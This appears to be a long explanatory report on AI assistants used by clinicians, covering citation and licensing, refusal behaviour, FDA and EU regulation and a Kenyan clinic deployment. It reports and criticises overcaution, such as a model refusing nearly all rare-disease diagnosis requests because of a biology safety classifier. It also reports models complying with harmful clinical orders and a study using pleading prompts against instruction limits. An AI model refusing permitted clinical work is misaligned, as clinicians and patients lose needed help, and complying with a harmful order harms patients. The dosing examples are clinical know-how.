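There seems to be no public evidence that advertisers affect which papers the tool retrieves. An advertisement could still affect the physician, who sees it just before she reads about treatment. Drug marketers are also interested in the answers. ZoomRx, which sells research to them, concedes that they can't directly shape what an AI writes, but urges them to measure how often their brands appear in answers to physicians, as a first step towards appearing more often. This is a sales pitch and doesn't show that anyone has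 succeeded. One legitimate way to try would be to publish more papers about a drug, which would give the search more to find.

Licensing more directly affects which sources the software cites. Paragi lists agreements that give OpenEvidence the full text of the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA journals, Cochrane's systematic reviews and cancer treatment guidelines. With full text, the software can find a dose adjustment deep in an article, but for an unlicensed journal it may have only the abstract. Licensed journals could therefore be cited more often even when another journal has the better study. The licence doesn't necessarily let the clinician open the article, and a link to a paywall is of little use during a visit.

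Lotan and colleagues found that a few journals dominated the references more in some specialties than in others, which could reflect either licensing or where the best research appears. OpenEvidence could test whether licensing is the cause by asking the same questions before and after it signs an agreement with a publisher and counting how often that publisher's journals appear. Commercial sources can also displace better ones when no licence is involved. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's AI summaries cited commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline more often than the top search results did, and academic and government sites less often.

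## When to refuse a clinician, and what to offer instead

An assistant can decline to answer when it can't find a good source. Companies make assistants refuse medical questions because someone might misuse the answer, the answer might be wrong, or the company might face legal action. Fear of misuse is no reason to refuse a licensed physician who wants to treat her patient, although an assistant that can't tell she is a physician may refuse anyway. The other two reasons apply to her as much as to anyone.

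Suppose a physician asks at two in the morning how much enoxaparin to give an 82-year-old woman with a clot, and the assistant declines. The physician can delay treatment until a pharmacist calls back, search the web and find a worse source, or guess from the lab's kidney function result of 32 and give twice the right dose. The patient bears the consequences in each case, and the company behind the assistant probably never hears about them.

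### How accurate an answer has to be

Suppose that a right answer gains the patient b compared with no answer, and that a wrong answer costs her h if the clinician acts on it. The assistant is right with probability p, and the clinician catches a share c of its errors. Answering is better than refusing when:

p × b > (1 − p) × (1 − c) × h

Solving for p gives the accuracy the assistant needs:

p > (1 − c) × h ÷ (b + (1 − c) × h)

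| Cost of a wrong answer (h) | Clinician catches no errors | Catches a fifth | Catches three fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to b | 50% | 44% | 29% |
| 10 times b | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| 100 times b | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

If the harm from an uncaught error (h) is ten times the benefit of a right answer (b), an assistant that is right 85% of the time should answer a cardiologist who catches 60% of its errors, but not a dermatologist who catches 20%. The dermatologist needs the help more, though, and a right answer is worth more to her patient because she is less likely to know it already. If it is worth twice as much, the accuracy required to answer her falls to 80%, the same as for the cardiologist.

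The tenfold ratio is an assumption, and the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that it can be far too high. On balance, only 16% of the assistant's right answers there turned a wrong decision into a right one, and of the decisions that were wrong after wrong advice, only 28% had been right before. If every wrong decision does equal harm, h was only about 1.7 times b. The physicians ended up right in about a third of the cases with wrong advice, so the assistant was worth consulting if it was right more than 53% of the time. It was right on 86.4% of the questions the researchers drew from, well above that threshold. With h at ten times b, the threshold would have been 87%, slightly above the assistant's accuracy.

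The formula also assumes that clinicians use every correct answer. Those physicians rejected 36% of the useful advice, and losing that share of the gain raises the threshold from 80% to 86%. Omissions raise it further, because clinicians seldom notice them.

A single value for h, like an average score, can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 answers are right and gain b each, 49 are wrong and lose 10b each, and one kills a patient and loses 1,000b. If nobody catches the errors, the answers gain 950b and lose 1,490b. Refusing would be better, even though the 95% accuracy is above the table's 91%.

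Nobody knows the exact chance that an assistant will answer a particular question correctly. An assistant that is right 85% of the time overall might be right on 95% of the questions that a drug label settles and 75% of the rest, if the two groups are the same size. If answering does more good than harm only when accuracy is above 89%, answering everything does net harm, and refusing everything loses the benefit of answering the first group. Developers therefore gain a lot by sorting questions, even roughly. Whether the search found a passage that contains the dose may be a better guide than the model's stated confidence.

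### How often models refuse legitimate questions

Outright refusals are rare in most current models. *HealMed* (2026) measured them in four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. None of the models refused a question in English, although the older GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu.

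Claude Fable 5 was a large exception when it came out in June 2026. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, counted refusals separately from wrong answers:

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 17.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
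| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| RareBench (rare disease diagnosis) | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On MedQA, 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals were on basic science questions. Based on the published shares, it refused about 30% of those questions and 3% of the more clinical ones. But the RareBench cases were clinical, and the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to list possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. When it answered, it was at least as accurate as the other models on almost every test, so poor medical knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

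*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared misuse for biological weapons. A separate program, called a classifier, screens requests and is supposed to send blocked ones to a less capable model. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of that fallback in 1,945 refusals. They called the model directly through Anthropic's developer interface, so the fallback may have worked for people using Anthropic's apps.

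In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It also promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology and toxicology still went to the less capable model, so a genuine clinician who asks about them can get a worse answer because of a safeguard meant for other people.

A model's refusal rate also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.2% of MedQA questions, but 33.5% of harmless instructions to a robot that attends to patients, according to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). The 72 models in that test refused 11.9% on average. A hospital that lets an assistant carry out tasks can't assume it will refuse as rarely as it did in a question-and-answer test.

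### Whether a stated profession or a verified licence helps

Counting only outright refusals misses answers that omit what the clinician needed. *IatroBench* compared models' answers to doctors and to patients who described the same problem. For actions that conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a drug-tapering schedule, answers to patients included the right action 13.1 percentage points less often than answers to doctors. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that the comparison covered 22 scenarios and five models, and that the answers to patients didn't indicate that anything was missing.

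Stating a profession doesn't always help. Removing the mention of a specialist physician from the RareBench prompt made little difference, and Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. The subject of a question mattered more than who was asking. In this second run, Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection of mostly inherited metabolic diseases, but 48.8% of those from a collection that included many adult autoimmune diseases.

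In law, stating a profession can even make a model more likely to refuse. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small models harmless tasks from criminal cases and found that opening with a phrase such as "I'm a defense lawyer" made refusals two to 20 times as frequent. An earlier version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), reports that Apertus went from 4 refusals to 34 on sexual topics when the user claimed to be a lawyer, while Qwen 3 seldom refused whoever was asking. The models may associate such claims with attempts to get around their safeguards. Nobody has shown that a physician's introduction has this effect on larger models, but a clinician who gets an odd refusal could try again without mentioning their profession.

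A verified licence should be more convincing evidence that a user is a clinician than a typed claim, which anyone can make. To join ChatGPT for Clinicians, a physician, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist needs a federal provider number and a licence that an outside company can verify. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists cited search, document drafting and research reports among the features, but not fewer refusals. OpenAI could easily measure whether the clinician version refuses less often than the ordinary one by asking both the same legitimate questions.

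Anthropic loosens its safeguards for some verified professionals. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says its Life Sciences Verification Program is for research and development, so an emergency physician treating a poisoned patient doesn't clearly qualify.

### What company policies require

Neither company's rules on licensed advice give an assistant a reason to refuse a clinician. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and forbid automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. A physician who asks about her own patient is the licensed professional, and she reviews the answer before acting on it.

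The previous wording banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional. Many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explains that it continued to do so. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users. If the terms do shift liability, refusing a clinician adds little legal protection, because she has already accepted responsibility for the decision. A later section covers whether courts are likely to agree.

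Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific and classifies a recommendation to start, stop or adjust a drug or its dose as high-risk. Someone with the right training, and a licence where the law requires one, must review the recommendation before it reaches the patient, and the patient must be told that AI helped produce it. Many physicians who use AI to look up a dose between appointments probably don't tell the patient. The policy exempts cases where the model applies a fixed rule without using judgment, which might cover the apixaban dose but not the choice of drug.

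The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, also reserves refusal and partial answers for certain kinds of harmful instruction (OpenAI, 2025). Where the model may be wrong, the Spec recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. This division makes sense for clinicians, who can do more with an uncertain answer than most users can.

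### What to offer instead of a refusal

The threshold formula compares a full answer with none, but an assistant has options in between. It can give a conditional answer, name the missing fact, give a range with its source, or refer the clinician to someone who knows more. Each keeps some of the benefit of a full answer and makes an error easier to catch.

Models don't always give a conditional answer when they should. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) includes 60 cancer treatments that suited the patient's tumour but needed an oncologist's review, for instance because the patient was very frail. The correct label was "partially supported", and the instructions explained when to use it. Versions of GPT-4o failed to apply it in at least 59 of the 60 cases. GPT-4o is an old model, but developers should still test whether their assistant can give conditional answers before relying on it for them.

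Suppose a physician asks how much enoxaparin to give a three-week-old girl, born at term and weighing 3.5 kg, who has a clot in a leg vein. The US label gives no dose for children, so treating her is off-label, meaning outside the uses that the regulator has approved. The evidence comes mostly from small studies. After a refusal, the physician might borrow the adult dose of 1 mg per kilogram, which is too low for most newborns because they clear the drug faster. A more useful answer, with links to the guideline and studies, would be:

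"The US label gives no dose for children. Guidelines have usually started babies under two months at 1.5 mg/kg every 12 hours, and some studies found that full-term newborns needed about 1.7 mg/kg. For 3.5 kg, that is about 5.3 to 6.0 mg per dose. I recommend checking her anti-Xa level, which shows the drug's effect, four to six hours after a dose, and adjusting the dose to reach 0.5 to 1 unit/mL. I don't have her kidney function or platelet count, and either could change the plan. A paediatric haematologist or pharmacist should confirm the dose before the first injection."

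It is reasonable to give a range on thin evidence here because the blood test lets the physician correct a dose that turns out too high or too low, which lowers h in the formula. A physician who injects a drug into the fluid around the spine has no such chance to correct the dose. If the assistant finds no source for that dose, it should withhold the number and still give the rest of what it found.

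The assistant should also explain why it is withholding the dose. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* points out that the same vague refusal can result from a lack of knowledge or from a safety rule. A physician who reads "I found no published dose for this age" learns that other sources may not have one either, while one who reads "A safety filter blocked this question" can probably find the dose in a reference book.

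Sometimes the clinician's request is itself a mistake, such as an order for double the right dose. Models often comply too readily with such requests. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), 20 models made potentially harmful choices in response to 16.6% of prepared clinical instructions, and 10.1% when they also got a brief safety reminder. Before writing such an order, the assistant should show the calculation and ask the physician to confirm or correct it. Developers who add reminders should also count how many safe orders the assistant then delays.

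In an emergency, the assistant should give the first step before anything else. (US rules on decision support also treat time-critical uses differently, as the next section explains.) Suppose a farm worker reaches a small rural hospital drooling and wheezing, with tiny pupils, after spraying an organophosphate insecticide. The answer could begin:

"Give atropine now, 2 to 5 mg intravenously, and double the dose every three to five minutes until his lungs are clear. Give oxygen and be ready to intubate. Have staff in protective gear remove his clothes and wash his skin. Call Poison Help at 1-800-222-1222 while you treat him, and ask about pralidoxime."

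The poison centre is a good referral because it answers at any hour and its specialists can follow the case by phone. Telling the physician to "consult a toxicologist" would give them nothing to do in the next five minutes. In *IatroBench*'s scenario of a severe allergic reaction with no epinephrine available, even answers addressed to physicians contained only 38% of the expected actions.

Organophosphates are chemically related to nerve agents, so a weapons filter might also block a question like this. A hospital that builds its own assistant should find out what appears on the screen when that happens. All of Fable 5's RareBench refusals came back as empty text. The hospital's software could instead send the question to another model immediately and show the poison centre's number while the physician waits.

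## The FDA's criteria for decision support and the independent-review requirement

US law treats some software as a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Whether an AI assistant counts as a device depends partly on who uses it. A program that suggests antibiotics to physicians can fall outside device regulation, while one that gives the same advice to patients is legally a device.

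The legal definition of a medical device covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, which on its face includes software that recommends a drug. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, excluded some of that software. Decision support software must meet four criteria to be excluded, and the FDA calls software that meets all four Non-Device CDS (clinical decision support). After a public comment period, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can still regulate a type of excluded software as a device by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

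The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance does not bind the agency or developers, and developers may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. It mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods a program might use, and never mentions language models, so applying it to an AI assistant takes some interpretation.

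### Images, patient information and recommendations

Under the first criterion, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing. It may use finished results, such as a potassium level of 4.0 mmol/L or a radiologist's written report. An assistant that calculates creatinine clearance from one laboratory value meets this criterion.

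Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information and a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry can meet the agency's criteria, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated blood tests over 24 hours can't. An assistant that reads a patient's record and checks whether her creatinine is stable seems closer to the blood chemistry software, but the agency doesn't say how many readings make a pattern.

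Under the second criterion, the software may instead use the kind of information clinicians discuss with each other about a patient, along with sources such as guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and drug labels. The FDA expects those sources to be accurate, independently verified and free of material omissions. A tool that answers from the apixaban label easily meets this criterion. A general chatbot also draws on training text that nobody verified, and the guidance doesn't settle whether such text counts as an input.

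The third criterion requires the software to support or make recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA's definition of a professional covers anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state to provide care, including dentists, respiratory therapists and technologists. The software must inform the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. A list of treatments, even a ranked one, meets the criterion, but a single specific instruction normally doesn't.

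The FDA's examples of acceptable software include programs that recommend how to use a drug in line with its current label. There is therefore a good case that the answer for the 82-year-old woman, "Give apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day," passes, even though it sounds like a specific instruction. The case is weaker for a newborn's enoxaparin dose, because the label gives no dose for children. A developer would have to rely on another of the FDA's examples, such as software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers.

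### What independent review requires

The fourth criterion is the hardest for an AI assistant to meet. The software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on that recommendation in deciding about an individual patient. The FDA recommends giving her four kinds of information. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the enoxaparin dose for the 82-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg.

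| What the FDA recommends providing | What it could mean for enoxaparin |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended professional and the intended patients | Labeled doses for adults, for prescribers, when there is time to check |
| The inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Age, sex, weight and a stable creatinine, with a warning not to enter the laboratory's eGFR as a clearance |
| The method, the data behind it and the validation results, in plain language | The label's rule and the Cockcroft–Gault formula, plus how often the software gave the right dose in tests and for which patients |
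| What the software knows and doesn't know about this patient | A clearance of 21 mL/min, and no information about bleeding or past reactions to heparin |

Only the information in the last row has to appear in the answer itself. A company can put the other three items in the product's labeling, which a physician is unlikely to check while seeing a patient.

The requirements in the third row are demanding. The description of the data should let a clinician judge whether the data represent her own patients, and the validation results should show any groups for which the software performed poorly or was not tested. The FDA makes no exception for proprietary software. It also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overloading the reader, which is a reason not to attach 33 undifferentiated references to an answer. Some developers may need to test whether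 users can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

### Why urgent uses fail

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it says can cause errors of commission and omission and grows when urgent action is needed. Its examples of software that counts as a device include an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and a program that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates when to give the antidote.

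The digoxin example closely resembles the farm worker with insecticide poisoning. An assistant intended to tell a physician to "give atropine now" would be a device, however good the advice. A company that wants to avoid device regulation therefore has a reason to make its assistant refuse emergency questions, where a refusal can do the most damage. The company could instead state that the assistant isn't for emergencies and let it answer anyway. That might not be enough, because the FDA can look past a company's statements when deciding what a product is for.

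Having time to review advice also protects clinicians less than the FDA assumes. As evidence on automation bias, the agency cites a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. In the more recent trial with planted errors, physicians with AI training had 75 minutes for six cases, and bad advice still lowered their scores.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, as failing the third criterion. The agency replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026. A single recommendation still fails the criterion, but under a policy called enforcement discretion, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA can change its policy without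 approval from Congress.

The January 29 version removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the explanation of the third criterion. Urgency now falls mainly under the fourth, although several examples still cite both criteria.

Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the changes as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Which description is right depends on the product. Little changed for software that reads scans or advises patients, but the new policy on single recommendations matters a lot for chatbots, which often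 answer with one diagnosis or one drug.

Supporters of the change had been unhappy with the 2022 version, which differed sharply from its draft and was poorly received, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, promoted the revision by arguing that the agency had to adapt to the times. The agency made the change without first seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review. A day later, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, JD Supra reports.

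The phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" is also hard to apply. Suppose a physician asks about a urinary infection in a 74-year-old man with poor kidney function and a penicillin allergy. If two antibiotics would be reasonable and the assistant names only one, its answer falls outside the wording of the new policy. The FDA doesn't explain who decides how many options are appropriate, and the software may also get the number wrong. Listing both drugs and the reason for preferring one avoids the problem and lets the physician compare them.

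### Six typical cases

The FDA's examples make it possible to classify six typical cases. The table assumes that the software meets every criterion not mentioned.

| Case | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A physician asks which antibiotic fits a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Not a device if the software lists options, and enforcement discretion if it names the only appropriate one | The software advises a professional, who has time to review the basis |
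| A physician uploads a photograph of a rash | Device | The software analyses a medical image |
| A physician asks for a patient's cardiovascular risk over the next ten years | Enforcement discretion | A single risk estimate, with no urgent decision |
| A physician asks for the same patient's risk over the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is time-critical |
| A patient asks the antibiotic question | Device | The software advises someone who isn't a professional |
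| A physician gets a recommendation with no stated basis | Device | She can't review it independently |

The antibiotic and cardiovascular cases come almost directly from the FDA's guidance. The cardiovascular example uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for a heart hormone. If the software used the same inputs to forecast the next 24 hours instead, it would be regulated.

A phone photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason. If the physician instead typed "a ring-shaped red rash with a clear centre", the assistant would pass the first criterion. But her description is useful only if she noticed the right features, and the assistant can't correct it without an image of the skin, so the unregulated route may produce the worse answer.

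These labels apply to what a company intends a software function to do, not to each answer it gives. That works well for a program with one purpose, but a clinician could bring all six cases to a general assistant in one afternoon. When a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA's policy is to assess the device functions, but a chatbot has no obvious boundary between the two.

### The licence as a safeguard

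A genuine credential lowers the level of regulation because the professional is legally considered a check on the software. The FDA applied similar reasoning to generative AI in a discussion paper published in August 2026. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper treats functions for patients as potentially riskier because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Checking users' licences, as OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians do, should help a company show that its product is for professionals.

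In practice, the patient may get no more protection than the physician does. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't fall under the FDA's oversight. Their makers usually say the products aren't for diagnosis or treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that such a statement can't settle whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version for consumers, is a medical device, because the FDA may also consider a product's design and how the company knows people use it. This reading of the rules is persuasive, since OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, but the FDA doesn't seem to have acted on it so far.

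The exclusion also requires the user to hold a licence but not to know the subject. Under the guidance, a dermatologist who asks about a blood thinner counts as a professional just as a cardiologist does. The FDA's examples partly address this by requiring that the intended user have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. A developer can promise that for a kidney failure tool aimed at kidney specialists, but not for an assistant that answers any licensed professional on any topic.

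Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that some provider groups have told the FDA that developers, rather than clinicians, should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in this position because clinicians may be liable for following a wrong answer, as a later section shows. But they are right that a physician can't test a model on thousands of cases before using it on a patient.

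### Whether anyone can review a language model's basis

A physician can review the sources behind an answer if the assistant quotes and links them, and she can redo a calculation. But she can't review how the model got from those sources to its recommendation. That process took billions of numerical operations, and any explanation the model writes is also generated text, which may not describe them.

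A physician can check an apixaban dose without knowing how the model works, because the label's rule and the patient's age, weight and creatinine are enough to establish the answer. Knowing how the model works matters much more when the assistant ranks six possible diagnoses. No source ranks the second above the third for this particular patient, so she would have to rank them herself to know whether the order is right.

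The training data is even less accessible. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represents their patients, but companies rarely describe a general model's training text in enough detail for this. Companies that build medical products on another firm's model may not know what it was trained on. The FDA suggests in its discussion paper that model developers could voluntarily file such information with it. The files would be confidential, so they would help the FDA's reviewers but not physicians.

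One of the FDA's examples, a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram, suggests how strict the criterion could be. The maker discloses the program's intended use, its overall performance and that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites. The FDA still considers the program a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the data and doesn't identify the variables that most influenced each recommendation. A general chatbot that answers from training alone gives the clinician less information than this program does.

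The other example ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails the criterion because users can't get the full study reports, and because the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings from the drugs' labels. An assistant that cites paywalled articles, or dozens of studies without indicating which ones enrolled similar patients, seems to have the same faults. Many assistants that clinicians already use would be devices under a strict reading of the criterion.

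The requirement can be read more leniently, because the statute concerns what the software is intended to enable and the FDA accepts alternative ways of meeting it. An assistant that quotes the supporting passage, lists the patient facts it used and marks what is missing arguably gives a clinician what she needs to review its answers independently for most questions about labeled drugs. This reading is reasonable when a source settles the answer, but much weaker for open-ended diagnosis and for plans that combine many judgments.

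Neither reading requires anyone to carry out the review. Software can satisfy the criterion even if its users seldom open a source, and earlier sections described evidence that many users don't open sources and that some who do are still misled. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, however, German general practice trainees typically described working out their own diagnoses before asking a language model to challenge them. A clinician who does this relies less on the software than one who reads its answer first, whatever the product's legal status.

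Independent review also does little to catch errors of omission, such as the missed itraconazole interaction. Following the FDA's advice to state what is unknown about the patient would alert the clinician if the assistant had no medication list, but not if it had the list and overlooked the drug.

### Chatbots that give device-like advice

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep general chatbots within the FDA's criteria for unregulated decision support. The detailed figures here come from the study's 2024 preprint.

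The researchers used the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorization, that it could only support a professional's decisions, and that it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. They then asked each model a question about preventive care and presented it with an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose. Finally, a user who claimed to be an intern pleaded for help, saying they did not know what to do. The researchers ran five scenarios five times each, for 25 responses per model at each stage.

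| Request | GPT-4 gave device-like advice | Llama 3 gave device-like advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3 initially gave device-like advice in four of its 25 preventive care responses, then replaced the text with an apology. Both models gave less device-like advice after the plea than after the emergency question, although the plea was meant to elicit such advice.

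The results show that a written instruction didn't reliably keep these models' output within a legal category. This doesn't mean the advice was dangerous, because a response counted as a violation if it named a specific treatment for an emergency, even the right one. The preprint calls all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but its table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for both an opioid overdose and a severe allergic reaction, neither of which aspirin treats.

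Whether a chatbot is legally a device depends on its intended use, so device-like output alone doesn't make it one. However, such output makes a company's statement of intended use less convincing, because the company can run the same test and see what its product does. Both models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at following instructions to avoid device-like output. But an assistant that followed those instructions would withhold emergency treatment advice from a real physician.

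Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorize general decision support. The agency normally authorizes a device for a particular use, such as predicting which patients will deteriorate, but a chatbot will answer questions about almost anything.

### What the FDA has done since January

The FDA's August discussion paper moves partway towards that suggestion. In it, the FDA asked for comments on evaluating generative AI devices the way medicine evaluates clinicians, with broad tests of competence followed by checks in realistic or real use. The evaluation would cover the finished product, not only the underlying model, as Eglovitch (2026) explains in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy.

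The FDA's discussion paper would base the level of scrutiny on how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The consultancy Innolitics reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that advice on adjusting a diabetic patient's insulin ranks as high risk even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. The proposed tests cover doses that depend on weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values, so they could catch the errors in the enoxaparin example. Both false confidence and refusing too often would count as safety failures.

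These tests would apply only to devices, however, and the paper doesn't say which generative AI functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as a critical gap for developers and warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Patients, providers and device companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

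The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that none used generative AI. Innolitics describes an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to talk with patients, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment, which may be why the government doesn't count it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most companies are staying in areas where device rules don't apply until the FDA clarifies what it will require.

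### The European approach

The EU has no equivalent exclusion for software that advises professionals. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for diagnosing or treating individual patients, whether a physician or a patient reads the answer. It placed most software that informs such decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires certification by an outside body before sale. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* concludes that language models intended to influence clinical decisions fall under these rules, and that existing ones probably don't meet them. Developers must demonstrate safety and performance, and control later changes, which is difficult for a model that gives different answers to the same question. The EU's AI Act is due to add duties for high-risk medical AI. As in the United States, developers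 can keep general chatbots outside the device rules by stating that they aren't for clinical decisions. But a company that sells an assistant specifically to help physicians treat patients can't avoid the EU's device rules by showing physicians the sources of its answers.

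## Results and errors once assistants are in use

Few researchers have recorded what happened to patients when working clinics used a language model. Most of them worked with Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the United States.

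### An assistant that checks decisions in the background

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda gave to about half of its clinicians from late January to mid-April 2025. Each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software automatically sends what she has written to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice she can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

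Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic would have the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. To count errors, 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing who had used AI. They graded the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Those rates are very high, and two physicians grading the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). They didn't know which group a visit came from, so their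 disagreements shouldn't have favoured either group.

A bigger worry is that the raters saw only the notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, about 600 characters per visit by the end compared with 490, and good care can look like an error when the note is sparse. Better notes probably explain part of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in errors of history-taking, but they are less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of the authors work there.

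### How the staff came to heed the alerts

In the first month the tool achieved little. Treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. (Penda ran the software silently for that group, so it knew what the alerts would have been.)

Some of the reasons were mundane. The software had slowed down under load, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to type as they went. It also picked a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how her share of unresolved red alerts compared with her peers'. The share of red alerts left unresolved fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near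 40% in the group without it. But visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients didn't report a clear difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with AI and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients never answered. Such reports are also a doubtful measure of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who hadn't (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

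### The randomized trial

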